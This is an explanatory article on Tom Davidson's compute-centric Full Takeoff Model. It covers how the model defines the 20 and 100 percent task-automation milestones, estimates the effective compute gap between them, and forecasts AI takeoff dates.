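# When growth models say AI will automate 20 and 100 percent of tasks in the economy and in AI research

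## What does it mean for AI to automate 20 or 100 percent of tasks?

Some economic growth models forecast the year when artificial intelligence (AI) could do 20 percent of the mental work that people do for pay and the year when it could do all of it. Davidson (2023) built one such model, the Full Takeoff Model, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and described it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The research institute Epoch wrote the code. Takeoff is the period between AI that could have a massive economic effect and AI that could transform the world completely, and its length is measured as the number of years between the 20 and 100 percent milestones. The model gives four dates because Davidson applied both thresholds to the work behind all goods and services and, separately, to the work of improving AI. Epoch's later growth model, GATE, uses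 the same thresholds, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

A short interval between 20 and 100 percent automation would leave governments and researchers little time to react to early warnings or to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It would also make it more likely that a single company or country ends up far ahead of the rest.

### Growth models and tasks

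A growth model is a set of equations that relates an economy's annual output to the inputs used to produce it, and projects that output year by year. Output is usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services produced. According to a literature review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the main inputs in standard models are labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment). Economists attribute any output that these two inputs can't explain to technology.

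Such a model treats labour as a single quantity, which makes it hard to ask which parts of the work a machine could do. More recent growth theory therefore treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, a shift that *Occupational Tasks, Automation* (2025) describes. In the version that the economists Jones and Tonetti use, either labour or capital can perform any given task, and automation is the switch from labour to capital once capital is productive enough at that task relative to people. Their examples from the past include the combine harvester, which took over threshing from dozens of farm workers, and the software and simple machines that now do most of what typists and elevator operators did. A technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) states the same rule in terms of cost, with a firm automating a task as soon as a machine can do it no more expensively than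 a worker.

The model also has to specify how the tasks combine. The first full part of Davidson's study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, starts from a simple version that multiplies the inputs to all the tasks together. A tiny input to any one task then greatly reduces total output, and a zero input reduces it to zero. For example, suppose a firm has ten employees and two equally important tasks, writing and checking. Its output is the square root of the product of the number of people writing and the number checking (the square root ensures that twice the staff gives twice the output). With five people on each task, output is 5. With nine on one task and one on the other, it is 3, and with all ten on one task, it is zero. If machines take over the checking and do as much of it as ten people would, all ten employees can move to writing, and output rises to 10.

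Automating half of the tasks has doubled output, which matches Davidson's figure for the initial effect of automating half the tasks in an economy. Output can rise further as machines do more checking than ten people could. In the Full Takeoff Model, though, Davidson uses a related formula in which the tasks that still need people limit total output, however much AI does on the others.

### The two milestones

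The 20 percent milestone is the first year in which AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The 100 percent milestone is the first year in which it could readily automate all of them.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office and knowledge work, as well as parts of manual trades. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the example of a plumber. Seeing and hearing a leak, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next are all cognitive tasks, but purely physical work, such as turning the wrench, is not counted. An economy could therefore pass the 100 percent milestone while people still did all the physical work of plumbing, perhaps with an AI guiding their movements.

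The weight of a task is its share of all the pay that people earned in 2020. For each person, one multiplies the hours spent on the task by the hourly wage. One then adds up the results over everybody and divides by total earnings:

weight of task T = (all pay earned while doing T) / (all pay earned)

Suppose an economy consists of a lawyer who earns $60 an hour and a shop assistant who earns $15, both working 40 hours a week. The lawyer spends 20 hours writing letters and the assistant spends 4. Letter-writing accounts for $1,260 ($1,200 plus $60) of the $3,000 wage bill, so it has a weight of 42 percent, although it takes up only 30 percent of the hours. With this weighting, AI that can do well-paid work raises the automated share of tasks much more than AI that can do the same number of hours of badly paid work.

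Fixing the weights at one year's values matters more than it may seem to. Once machines do a task cheaply, the share of GDP that goes to it tends to shrink, as happened with agriculture. If the weights followed current spending, the tasks that AI had taken over would fade from the total and the measured share could stall while automation went on. (In a slide deck on the same model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the base year is 2022 rather than 2020, and the weights are shares of output.)

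The unit is the task, which is much smaller than a job. Tasks in the model are meant to be the smallest subtasks into which work divides, so that AI can either do each one or not. The definition of the 20 percent startpoint is therefore compatible with every job losing a fifth of its content and nobody being laid off. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, paraphrases the startpoint as AI that can do 20 percent of all human jobs, which makes it sound as if a fifth of the workforce would have nothing left to do.

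AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from the engineering work and workflow changes it requires, and could finish them within a year of making them a priority. This excludes tasks that AI can perform only in a demonstration. If an insurer would need to spend five years rebuilding its records before AI could handle its claims, AI cannot yet readily perform that task.

Here, AI counts as having automated a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power for it to produce more of the task than people produced before. If an AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough computing power to run one copy, it would have automated almost nothing, because one copy cannot replace hundreds of millions of workers. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write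 more than a billion equally good ones a day. The amount of AI needed to automate a task can also rise. If AI frees people from writing email, they may spend the time writing code, and replacing them at coding then takes more AI than it would have taken earlier.

Both milestones use the stricter notion of automating. The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) uses the looser one. It requires AI, in one system or many, that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks, even if only one copy can run. AGI could therefore, in principle, exist years before the 100 percent milestone. The distinction seldom matters in Davidson's simulations, because by the time anyone can train such a system, there is nearly always enough computing power to run many copies. Measuring the tasks AI can perform instead of the tasks it has automated changes the takeoff time by less than a year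 in most cases.

The definition does not take into account what the AI costs to run. The *Takeoff speeds report* justifies this with a rough estimate. An A100 chip, which rented for about $1 an hour at the time, does around 10^14 calculations a second. A standard median guess for the human brain is 10^15, so imitating a brain would cost about $10 an hour. By this estimate, AI that can do a task at all will soon do it more cheaply than a person. But the figure for the brain is very uncertain, and the report acknowledges that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be extremely expensive to run.

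### Two sets of tasks

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch's mathematical account of the model, gives separate production equations for goods and services, research on computer hardware, and research on AI software. Davidson reports the last two together, so each milestone has two versions.

In the version for goods and services, the tasks are all the cognitive work in the general economy, from accounting to diagnosing a plumbing problem. In the version for AI research, the tasks are only those involved in designing better chips and AI algorithms, and each task's weight is its share of that research. Davidson does not model the automation of research in other fields, such as medicine.

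The *Takeoff speeds report* uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared human abilities to a landscape and AI to a rising flood. In the model, the water level is the "effective compute" behind the largest AI system, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the area of each piece of land represents the value of a task, AI reaches the 20 percent milestone when a fifth of the land is under water. The economy and AI research have separate landscapes, so the same water level can cover most of one but only a small part of the other.

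"100 percent" means nearly all tasks, and some modellers avoid the figure altogether. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a date for 99 percent because AI in its model approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it, a deliberately cautious assumption. The last one percent could delay progress for a month or for decades, depending on how much the remaining tasks limit everything else.

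### Why 20 percent, and what it is worth

Davidson wanted a starting point at which AI was already important but had not yet transformed the world. Five percent of tasks seemed too low, since one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach it. But 50 percent seemed too high, because AI might by then already be having roughly the transformative effect the forecast is meant to lead up to. He settled on 20 percent and called the choice "fairly arbitrary".

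The 20 percent startpoint is arbitrary, and the takeoff time depends on it. A startpoint of 10 percent would make every takeoff look longer without changing the path of AI. In one of his slides, Davidson responds to this objection with an alternative that needs no startpoint, which is to count backwards from the 100 percent milestone and ask how fast things are changing at each distance from it. In the median of his simulations, world output is doubling every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson says these growth rates are almost certainly too high, since the model assumes AI is put to work as soon as it is able.

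World GDP is about $100 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of it as pay. Twenty percent of that $50 trillion is $10 trillion, so the 20 percent milestone for goods and services corresponds to AI that could add roughly that much to world GDP each year if every organisation that stood to profit from it used it. One percent of tasks corresponds to about $0.5 trillion. In 2023, Davidson compared that figure with estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion for the whole AI market and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

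The $10 trillion figure is only a rough guide. It is somewhat too high in one respect, because much paid work has a physical component that AI without a body cannot do. But it is too low in others, because AI that costs less than the people it replaces will probably produce more than they did, and the extra output also pays for more machines and faster technical progress.

Automating 20 percent of tasks in AI research would involve far less money than automating 20 percent of tasks in the economy. Davidson put annual spending on hardware research below $100 billion and investment in AI software and hardware in the tens of billions. A fifth of such amounts is a few tens of billions of dollars at most, well under a tenth of one percent of world GDP, so AI could pass the 20 percent milestone in AI research without a noticeable effect on national economic statistics.

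### Measuring by GDP instead

Takeoff can also be defined by economic growth instead of task shares. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers the time it takes for annual growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent, and Davidson's summary uses 30 percent as the endpoint. The world economy has lately grown at about 3 percent a year. At the time of writing, its growth had last exceeded 5 percent in a single year in 2006, and its five-year average had last done so in 1974, so sustained growth above 5 percent would be a sign that something unusual was happening, unless the economy was just recovering from a war or a disaster. Output doubles in about 14 years at 5 percent growth and in under four years at 20 percent, a pace at which Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up with events.

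The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require choosing a growth rate as the startpoint. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The test depends on the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. He calculated from historical data that the five most recent doublings all had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. He guessed that the AI transition would have a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly under 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent.

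GDP is a useful measure because statistical offices already track it and it goes along with military power and technical progress. But it records what AI has done to the economy, which may lag far behind what AI can do, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. In the Full Takeoff Model, unlimited AGI with no additional machines and equipment would multiply GDP only about fourfold according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, or about sixfold according to Davidson's summary. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore barely change GDP growth, although it would matter enormously for almost everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, has criticised GDP measures on similar grounds.

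Task shares, by contrast, track capability, which is what matters if the worry is dangerous AI, but nobody can look them up. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges a risk that they are "made-up concepts derived from a growth model" with little connection to reality. Davidson still trusts his capability forecasts more than his GDP forecasts, because the GDP forecasts need all the same assumptions plus several more about regulation, scarce equipment and the tedious work of fitting AI into existing organisations. Those obstacles also differ between sectors. Regulators might keep AI out of hospitals for years while nothing stopped an AI company from using it on its own code, and a single GDP figure would hide the difference.

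The milestones describe what AI *could* do, and its economic effects may follow at a different speed. Capability might go from 20 to 100 percent in two years while laws and caution spread the effects over decades. Or more advanced AI might remove the obstacles that held back earlier systems, so that the effects arrive late and all at once. Davidson expects impact to generally unfold more slowly than capability, but he considers the second possibility an important exception. He thinks it plausible that AI will be capable of killing everyone before it adds $10 trillion a year to GDP, in which case anyone waiting for the 20 percent milestone to show up in economic statistics could wait too long.

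### Weaknesses of counting tasks

In the footnotes to the summary on Open Philanthropy's site, Davidson concedes several problems with task shares, including that they ignore running costs, which is probably the least serious. The most obvious problem is measurement. Saying that AI can perform 20 percent of tasks requires a list of the tasks, and the existing lists are crude. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* found that O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations and their tasks, describes computing work so broadly that almost everything an AI engineer does would fall under a single entry. Epoch proposed a finer catalogue for AI research alone. Without one, two careful people could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had passed 20 percent.

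Whether AI can do a task can also depend on whether related tasks are automated. For example, an AI may be able to draft a contract only if the preceding negotiation left a record it can read, which may depend on whether the negotiation was automated. Davidson's model leaves out this dependence and gives each task its own fixed threshold.

The list of tasks also changes over time. New tasks are central to modern economic theory, which *Global Automation Atlas* summarises as automation pushing people out of some work and new kinds of work drawing them back in. The Full Takeoff Model uses a fixed set of tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats a new task as a new use of some old task that AI cannot yet do, so the work left to people becomes more important as automation proceeds. This seems tolerable for the 100 percent milestone, since AI that can do every cognitive task can presumably do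 the new ones too. It works less well for the 20 percent milestone. By the time AI could do a fifth of the work of 2020, people may be spending a good part of their day on work that hardly existed in 2020, and the milestone doesn't measure how much of that work AI can do.

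## How does a growth model turn computing power into a date?

To estimate when AI will reach the two milestones, a model has to predict how many tasks AI will be able to do at each point in the future. The Full Takeoff Model predicts this from a single quantity, the effective compute of the largest AI training run. In a training run, a developer feeds an AI system large amounts of data and adjusts it until it performs well. The size of the run is the number of elementary calculations, or operations, the computers carry out. A larger run produces AI that can do more tasks. Some of that AI helps improve chips and algorithms, which make the next run larger. The model simulates this loop over the coming decades and records when AI passes each milestone.

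The model joins two older lines of work. The first, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, is the "biological anchors" framework of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. She used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then projected when someone could afford that many. Her framework gives a date for one very capable system but leaves out the less capable systems that would come before it. The second is the economics of automation, including a 2017 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which machines gradually take over the economy's tasks. Davidson considers his treatment of automation closest to a model that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2000. His main addition was a separate training requirement for each share of tasks, which lets AI well short of AGI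 speed up the research that leads to AGI.

### One step of the simulation

Each step of the simulation starts by working out the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Operations per dollar measures the quality of the chips. Software efficiency is 1 for 2020 algorithms, and it doubles when better algorithms achieve the same result with half the operations. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a run, each dollar buys 10^18 operations, and the algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The run uses 10^26 operations, but its effective compute is 10^27.

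This way of measuring progress depends on the large assumption that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with it. Better algorithms only reduce the amount required. In the model, AGI comes from improving and scaling up existing methods, and an entirely new approach to AI can appear only as a gain in efficiency.

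The model then estimates the share of tasks that AI from such a run can perform. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 effective operations are enough to train AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 are enough for all of them. The model fills in the rest of the curve mechanically, with each tenfold increase unlocking more tasks than the one before. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that going from 1 to 20 percent takes half as many tenfold increases as going from 20 to 100 percent, which puts the 1 percent threshold at 10^30. Davidson chose this ratio partly for convenience. He suspected that the first stretch was about as long as the second, or longer, but in scenarios with low training requirements this would have implied that AI could already do much more paid work than it evidently could.

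The model then checks whether there is enough computing power both to automate these tasks and to perform them. The report's central guess is that AI needs 10^17 operations a second to match one person at the hardest tasks and 10^15 at the easiest fifth. The later summary uses 10^16 for AGI. The report also assumes that AI researchers are 60 times as productive as human ones, multiplying a factor of 10 for thinking faster, 3 for not needing sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation.

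This check rarely delays automation. Suppose, for example, that a developer trains AGI with 10^32 effective operations over four months, or about 10^25 a second. A tenth of those computers could then run 100 million AI researchers, if each needs 10^16 operations a second. The report estimates that only about 20,000 good human researchers were working on AI software. At the best-guess requirement of 10^36 operations, the surplus is even larger, and Davidson calculates that the world could run around ten trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone trained it. The check matters mainly if AGI takes relatively little computation to train, because the world would then have far fewer chips when AGI arrives.

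Such a surplus could also make up for a training run that is too small. AI systems often do better if they spend longer on a problem, such as by producing many answers and picking the best. OpenAI found that choosing among 100 solutions improved performance on maths problems as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size did. Davidson thinks this could lower the training requirement for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Allowing for it in the model brings his best-guess dates forward by about five years.

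After calculating which tasks AI has taken over, the model divides the world's workers, capital and effective compute among the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Hardware research raises the number of operations per dollar, and software research raises efficiency. Part of GDP pays for new machines and chips. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the size of the workforce and the general level of technology follow trends from outside the model.

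New chips add to the ones already in use:

next year's computing power = this year's computing power + (GDP × share of GDP spent on chips × operations per dollar)

Part of this total goes to the largest training run, and the cycle starts again. Progress in software feeds back into research sooner than progress in hardware, because better software works immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design has no effect until factories have made the chips.

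With the best-guess inputs, this procedure puts full automation in about 2044, but other plausible inputs give very different years. Anyone can try other inputs with the public code in Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, which is labeled "work in progress".

### The gap between 20 and 100 percent

The two best-guess thresholds are 4 orders of magnitude apart, so AI that can do all of the work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of it. This difference is called the effective compute gap. Davidson considers a gap of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible and describes the evidence as only weakly informative.

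Existing AI systems put an upper limit on the gap between the training needed for 20 percent of tasks and for AGI. In July 2022, the largest publicly known training run was that of PaLM, a Google language model, at about 3 × 10^24 operations. Davidson's figure for AGI is 10^36, which is Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI raised by one order of magnitude because AGI is more demanding. The gap could therefore be no wider than the nearly 12 orders of magnitude between PaLM and AGI. Davidson also judged that a system with 300 times PaLM's training would still fall short of 20 percent of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 orders of magnitude. A cruder method in the *Takeoff speeds report* uses revenue. The market for AI was doubling about every two years, while training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. If AI could already do 1 percent of tasks, it would need more than four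 further doublings to reach 20 percent, which corresponds to a run of over 3 × 10^28 operations and a gap of at most 7.5 orders of magnitude.

To estimate the gap, Davidson looked at how much language models had improved with scale. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 was obviously better. He guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of language-based tasks would need two more steps of that size to do them all, which suggests a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude.

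The report also arrives at 5 orders of magnitude using test scores. Lukas Finnveden, another AI forecasting researcher, extrapolated how future models in the GPT series would do on a range of standard tests. In one version, scores on the easiest test would pass 90 percent with about 4 orders of magnitude less computing power than scores on the hardest. The report reduces this gap to 3 because training methods had become more efficient, then adds 2 because paid work is much more varied than a set of language tests that researchers chose to challenge current models. These adjustments are nearly as large as the measured gap, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

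In the board game Go, by contrast, 1 to 3 orders of magnitude of extra training were enough to get from intermediate amateur to best player in the world. But Go is a single activity, and the gap has to cover everything from the easiest to the hardest parts of the whole economy.

Comparisons with brains also suggest a small gap. From studies of brain scans, the report estimates that a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times as many operations to train, because it needs more data and more computation for each piece of data, which suggests a gap of 2 orders of magnitude.

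Davidson admits that this is a bold extrapolation. It assumes that larger brains cause higher IQ scores, but a study of siblings found a correlation between the two of only 0.18 within families, compared with 0.33 overall. This suggests that family circumstances explain part of the link. A more basic problem is that AI doesn't develop like a person whose IQ gradually rises. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head, yet it can do almost nothing else. If AI is good at some tasks long before it is good at others, the distance from 20 to 100 percent must be greater than the IQ comparison implies. The report allows for this by raising its brain-size estimate to between 2 and 3.

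The length of tasks suggests a wider gap. Feedback on whether an AI system predicted the next word of a text correctly can take seconds, but feedback on whether it planned a project well may take months. If every useful lesson takes a month of activity instead of ten seconds, training requires about 5 orders of magnitude more computation. If short lessons were enough for the first 20 percent of tasks but the last ones needed long lessons, the gap would be more than 5 orders of magnitude. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, but took about 20,000 times as many operations to train, probably in part because each game lasts so long. Davidson gives this argument little weight because researchers disagree about whether the length of lessons is a useful way to think about training.

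The gap could also be small because it is hard to automate part of a job. The report illustrates this with an imaginary economy of 100 basic tasks. Every job requires 90 of them, and reorganising a job around AI isn't practical until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, humans do all the work in nearly every job until AI has learned almost all the tasks, and then all the jobs change at about the same time. The one-year limit in the definition of "readily" strengthens the effect.

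Davidson weighted each consideration from 1 to 5 and used the weighted average as one guide to his overall figure of 4. He gave the most weight to the upper limit from AGI's own training requirement, and the least to task length and animal brains. His estimate is higher if AGI is harder to train. He expects a gap of 2 to 3 if training requires 10^30 operations, and 5 to 6 if it requires 10^38 or more.

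The figure of 4 is best read as an informed guess from 2022, since most of the evidence for it dates from the middle of that year or earlier. The comparisons with brains haven't aged in the same way, but they were among the weaker arguments. The estimate relied more on arguments from language models and their limitations, which describe systems that were several generations out of date by 2026. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

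### Wake-up

The time it takes to cross the gap depends on how much people invest in AI. In the model, investment follows recent trends until AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. Then governments and companies "wake up" to its potential and increase their spending much faster. Davidson expected that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world GDP. Annual investment in AI was only in the tens of billions, so he thought it could rise sharply.

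After wake-up, the labour and capital in hardware research grow by 17 percent a year instead of about 4, and the labour in software research grows by 25 percent instead of about 20. World spending on chips grows by 22 percent. The fraction of the world's chips that go into the largest training run roughly doubles each year until it reaches a ceiling. (These are continuously compounded rates, as are the other growth rates in the calculation.)

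There is no real precedent for such a surge, so the *Takeoff speeds report* relies on loose analogies. For chips, it considers the growth of munitions production in the Second World War (20 to 45 percent a year), the revenue growth of the chipmaker TSMC (14 to 29 percent) and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. For hardware research, the analogies include US defence research, which grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and US space research, which grew by 36 percent from a small base. The report calls the results "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

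The fraction of chips used in a single training run can change faster than anything else, because increasing it doesn't require new factories. The report sets the realistic maximum at a tenth of the world's computing power over a year. In 2022, the largest run was 3 to 4 orders of magnitude below that. If the room for growth were still that large when AI reached 20 percent of tasks, one company could buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year, carry out a run 100 times larger than any before it, and cross a small gap to 100 percent almost immediately. The report projected that the room would shrink to 1 or 2 orders of magnitude by 2030 as companies scaled up their training runs. Larger training runs early on can therefore make the later takeoff slower, although they might also bring wake-up sooner.

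The model's single switch at 6 percent is crude because investors respond gradually to demonstrations and revenue. Davidson calls the model's assumptions about investment "hacky".

### Crossing the gap without help from AI

If people developed ever more capable AI but never used it, the growth rates after wake-up would determine the speed of progress. Software efficiency would grow by 31 percent a year, because research spending grows by 25 percent a year and each doubling of cumulative spending has come with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

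For chips, each doubling of cumulative research spending has gone with about five doublings of operations per dollar. A jump in annual spending speeds up progress only gradually, because progress depends on the cumulative total. If the growth of annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 percent, the total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10 percent a year. Davidson therefore has operations per dollar doubling every three years at first, a growth rate of 23 percent, and faster later.

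Because the components of effective compute multiply together, their growth rates add up. Software contributes 31 percent, better chips 23, greater spending on chips 22, and the rising fraction of chips in the largest run 72, for a total of 148 percent. A rate of 230 percent is a tenfold increase each year, so 148 percent is about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, close to Davidson's rounded figure of 0.7. When the fraction reaches its ceiling, its 72 points disappear and progress slows to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. (It would slow further if chips weren't improving faster by then.)

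If the rising fraction covers one of the 4 orders of magnitude, everything else has to cover the other 3, which takes 7.5 years at 0.4 a year. Davidson rounds this to 8 years, or an average speed of 0.5:

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude per year = 8 years

With a gap of 2, the rising fraction would cover half the distance, and the crossing would take only two to three years. Halving the gap reduces the time by about two thirds. Cotra's projections have no surge in investment and give slower progress. At her rates, a gap of 4 would take 11 to 15 years.

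Without any help from AI, the Full Takeoff Model takes about 12 years instead of 8 because it includes things that slow progress and that the simple calculation leaves out. New chip designs take time to become finished chips, and each year's production only adds to a large existing stock. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number doesn't double their progress. The figure of 12 is approximate. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14.0 years for goods and services and 12.5 for AI research in the same kind of best-guess scenario.

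### What partial automation does to output

In reality, people would put the AI to work, and some of it would do AI research. The report starts with a simple formula for the combined research effort of people and AI, leaving out a constant that makes little difference:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the amount of AI labour, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. The human contribution shrinks gradually as f rises. With 10,000 researchers and enough AI to do the work of a million, the research input is 10,000 if AI has automated no tasks, 100,000 if it has automated half of them, and a million if it has automated all of them.

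AI labour grows much faster than the human workforce because chips and software are both improving. If C grows by 100 percent a year and AI has automated a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percent a year to software research, as much as the growth in human effort after wake-up. Above that threshold, AI is the larger source of growth. The threshold is also about 25 percent of tasks for hardware research, but about 45 percent for spending on chips, because this spending depends on GDP, and machines and buildings account for about half of GDP in this version of the model.

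The simple formula has a serious flaw, however. If AI has automated half the tasks, enough AI on that half can raise output without limit, even though nobody is doing any more of the other half. The Full Takeoff Model therefore uses a formula in which abundance in one task only partly makes up for scarcity in another. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When all tasks are equally important, it is:

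output = (average of q^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here q is how much of each task gets done, and ρ (rho) sets the strength of the bottleneck. When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks limit total output, and the limit tightens as ρ becomes more negative. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

Suppose that people start out doing one unit of every task, so that output is 1. AI then automates a share x of the tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the others, each of which now gets 1/(1−x) units. If AI does just as much of its own tasks, there are 1/(1−x) units of everything, and output rises to 1/(1−x). This is the minimum effect. For the maximum, imagine an unlimited amount of AI. An infinite quantity raised to the power −0.5 is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average and only the human tasks remain:

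output = ((1−x) × (1/(1−x))^(−0.5))^(−2) = 1/(1−x)^3

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum effect, 1/(1−x) | Maximum effect, 1/(1−x)^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 64 times |

At the 20 percent milestone, AI at most doubles output, however many copies run. Most of the acceleration comes later, when people give nearly all their attention to the few tasks left to them. Davidson expects the effect on research to be well above the minimum because, after wake-up, companies would use a large part of the world's computing power to run AI researchers.

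The maximum depends heavily on ρ, and there is little evidence about its value. With a ρ of −1, the cube becomes a square, and automating half the tasks could raise output at most fourfold. With a ρ of −0.25, the cube becomes a fifth power, and the limit is 32-fold. The formula also assumes that people move to the remaining tasks immediately. A translator who loses half her work to AI could easily spend more time on the other half, but she couldn't start designing chips without retraining.

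The same multipliers apply to the research work done each year and combine with human investment. If investment doubles the work and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large. But the effect on progress weakens over time, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

### The limit from physical capital

The table covers only tasks that people or AI can do. In the full model, equipment performs a fixed share of the work, and neither people nor AI can replace it. Even with unlimited AGI, output therefore reaches a limit until someone builds more equipment.

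The formula reproduces the lower of the two GDP ceilings mentioned earlier, fourfold and sixfold. If capital accounts for half of production and the bottleneck is as strong as in the table, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or four times the starting level. For hardware research, Davidson guesses that the ceiling is about 100 times the starting level, because designing chips depends much less on physical equipment than the economy as a whole does. Software research uses almost no machinery, so the model instead treats the computing power that researchers need for experiments as the scarce input.

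Davidson calls these ceilings a "wild guess", but the difference between them clearly affects the simulation. Unlimited AI could make the economy several times larger before running into a shortage of factories, while hardware research could still speed up by another factor of ten or more. The model probably exaggerates how long the economy would remain stuck. AI doesn't improve general technology in the model, so it takes many decades before the capital stock doubles every year, which the *Takeoff speeds report* calls unrealistically long. Billions of AGIs could presumably design factories that build more factories much sooner.

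### Crossing the gap with help from AI

When AI contributes to the research, the best-guess time between the two milestones falls from about 12 years to about 5. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the share of tasks AI automates, x, rises evenly as effective compute crosses the gap, and that AI speeds up progress by the minimum factor of 1/(1−x). At the start, with 20 percent of tasks automated, each stretch of the gap takes 80 percent as long as it would without AI. At the end, it takes almost no time. The average is 40 percent, and 40 percent of 12 years is just under 5 years. In the model itself, AI speeds up progress by more than the minimum, but diminishing returns and shortages of capital slow it down.

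Davidson summarises the effect as a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but the appendix that compares runs with and without AI automation gives factors from 1.7 to 4.5 for goods and services, depending on the scenario. In the most pessimistic scenario for growth and research, AI shortens the crossing from 46.5 to 27.0 years. In a scenario where AGI is very hard to train but the other inputs keep their best-guess values, AI shortens the crossing from 63.6 to 15.7 years, because its contributions have much more time to build on each other.

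Because of the same feedback, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner if the computing power AGI requires stays fixed. For example, if AGI requires 10^36 operations and the gap is 6 orders of magnitude instead of 4, AI can perform 20 percent of tasks at 10^30 operations instead of 10^32. AI then starts to accelerate research earlier, which brings AGI forward even though getting from 20 to 100 percent takes longer. A narrower gap delays AGI and leaves much less warning before it.

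## What dates does the Full Takeoff Model give, and how firm are they?

The best-guess run of the Full Takeoff Model reaches full automation in about 2044, but most of the inputs are so uncertain that a single run gives little idea of the range of plausible dates. Davidson and Epoch therefore ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo analysis). In half of the runs, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks in the economy by early 2043, and the median takeoff time was about three years. These forecasts are from 2023, and later data have made some of the inputs out of date.

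### The 10,000 simulations

For each input, Davidson chose a best guess, a "conservative" value that makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" value that makes it faster. Half of the draws fell on each side of the best guess, and within each half they were spread evenly on a log scale. For example, if an input has a conservative value of 1, a best guess of 10 and an aggressive value of 1,000, half of the draws fall between 1 and 10, a quarter between 10 and 100, and a quarter between 100 and 1,000.

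Davidson instead took the training requirement for AGI from Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold as in the best guess. He also reduced the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, from 10 to 4 percent.

The inputs drawn for each run were correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. A high AGI requirement tends to come with a wide effective compute gap. A low AGI requirement tends to come with fast growth in investment, since investment would start from a smaller base. Davidson suspects he made these correlations too strong, which would produce too many extreme outcomes. But no draw could fall outside the range he had chosen for that input, which would produce too few. The extremes of the results are therefore less reliable than the middle.

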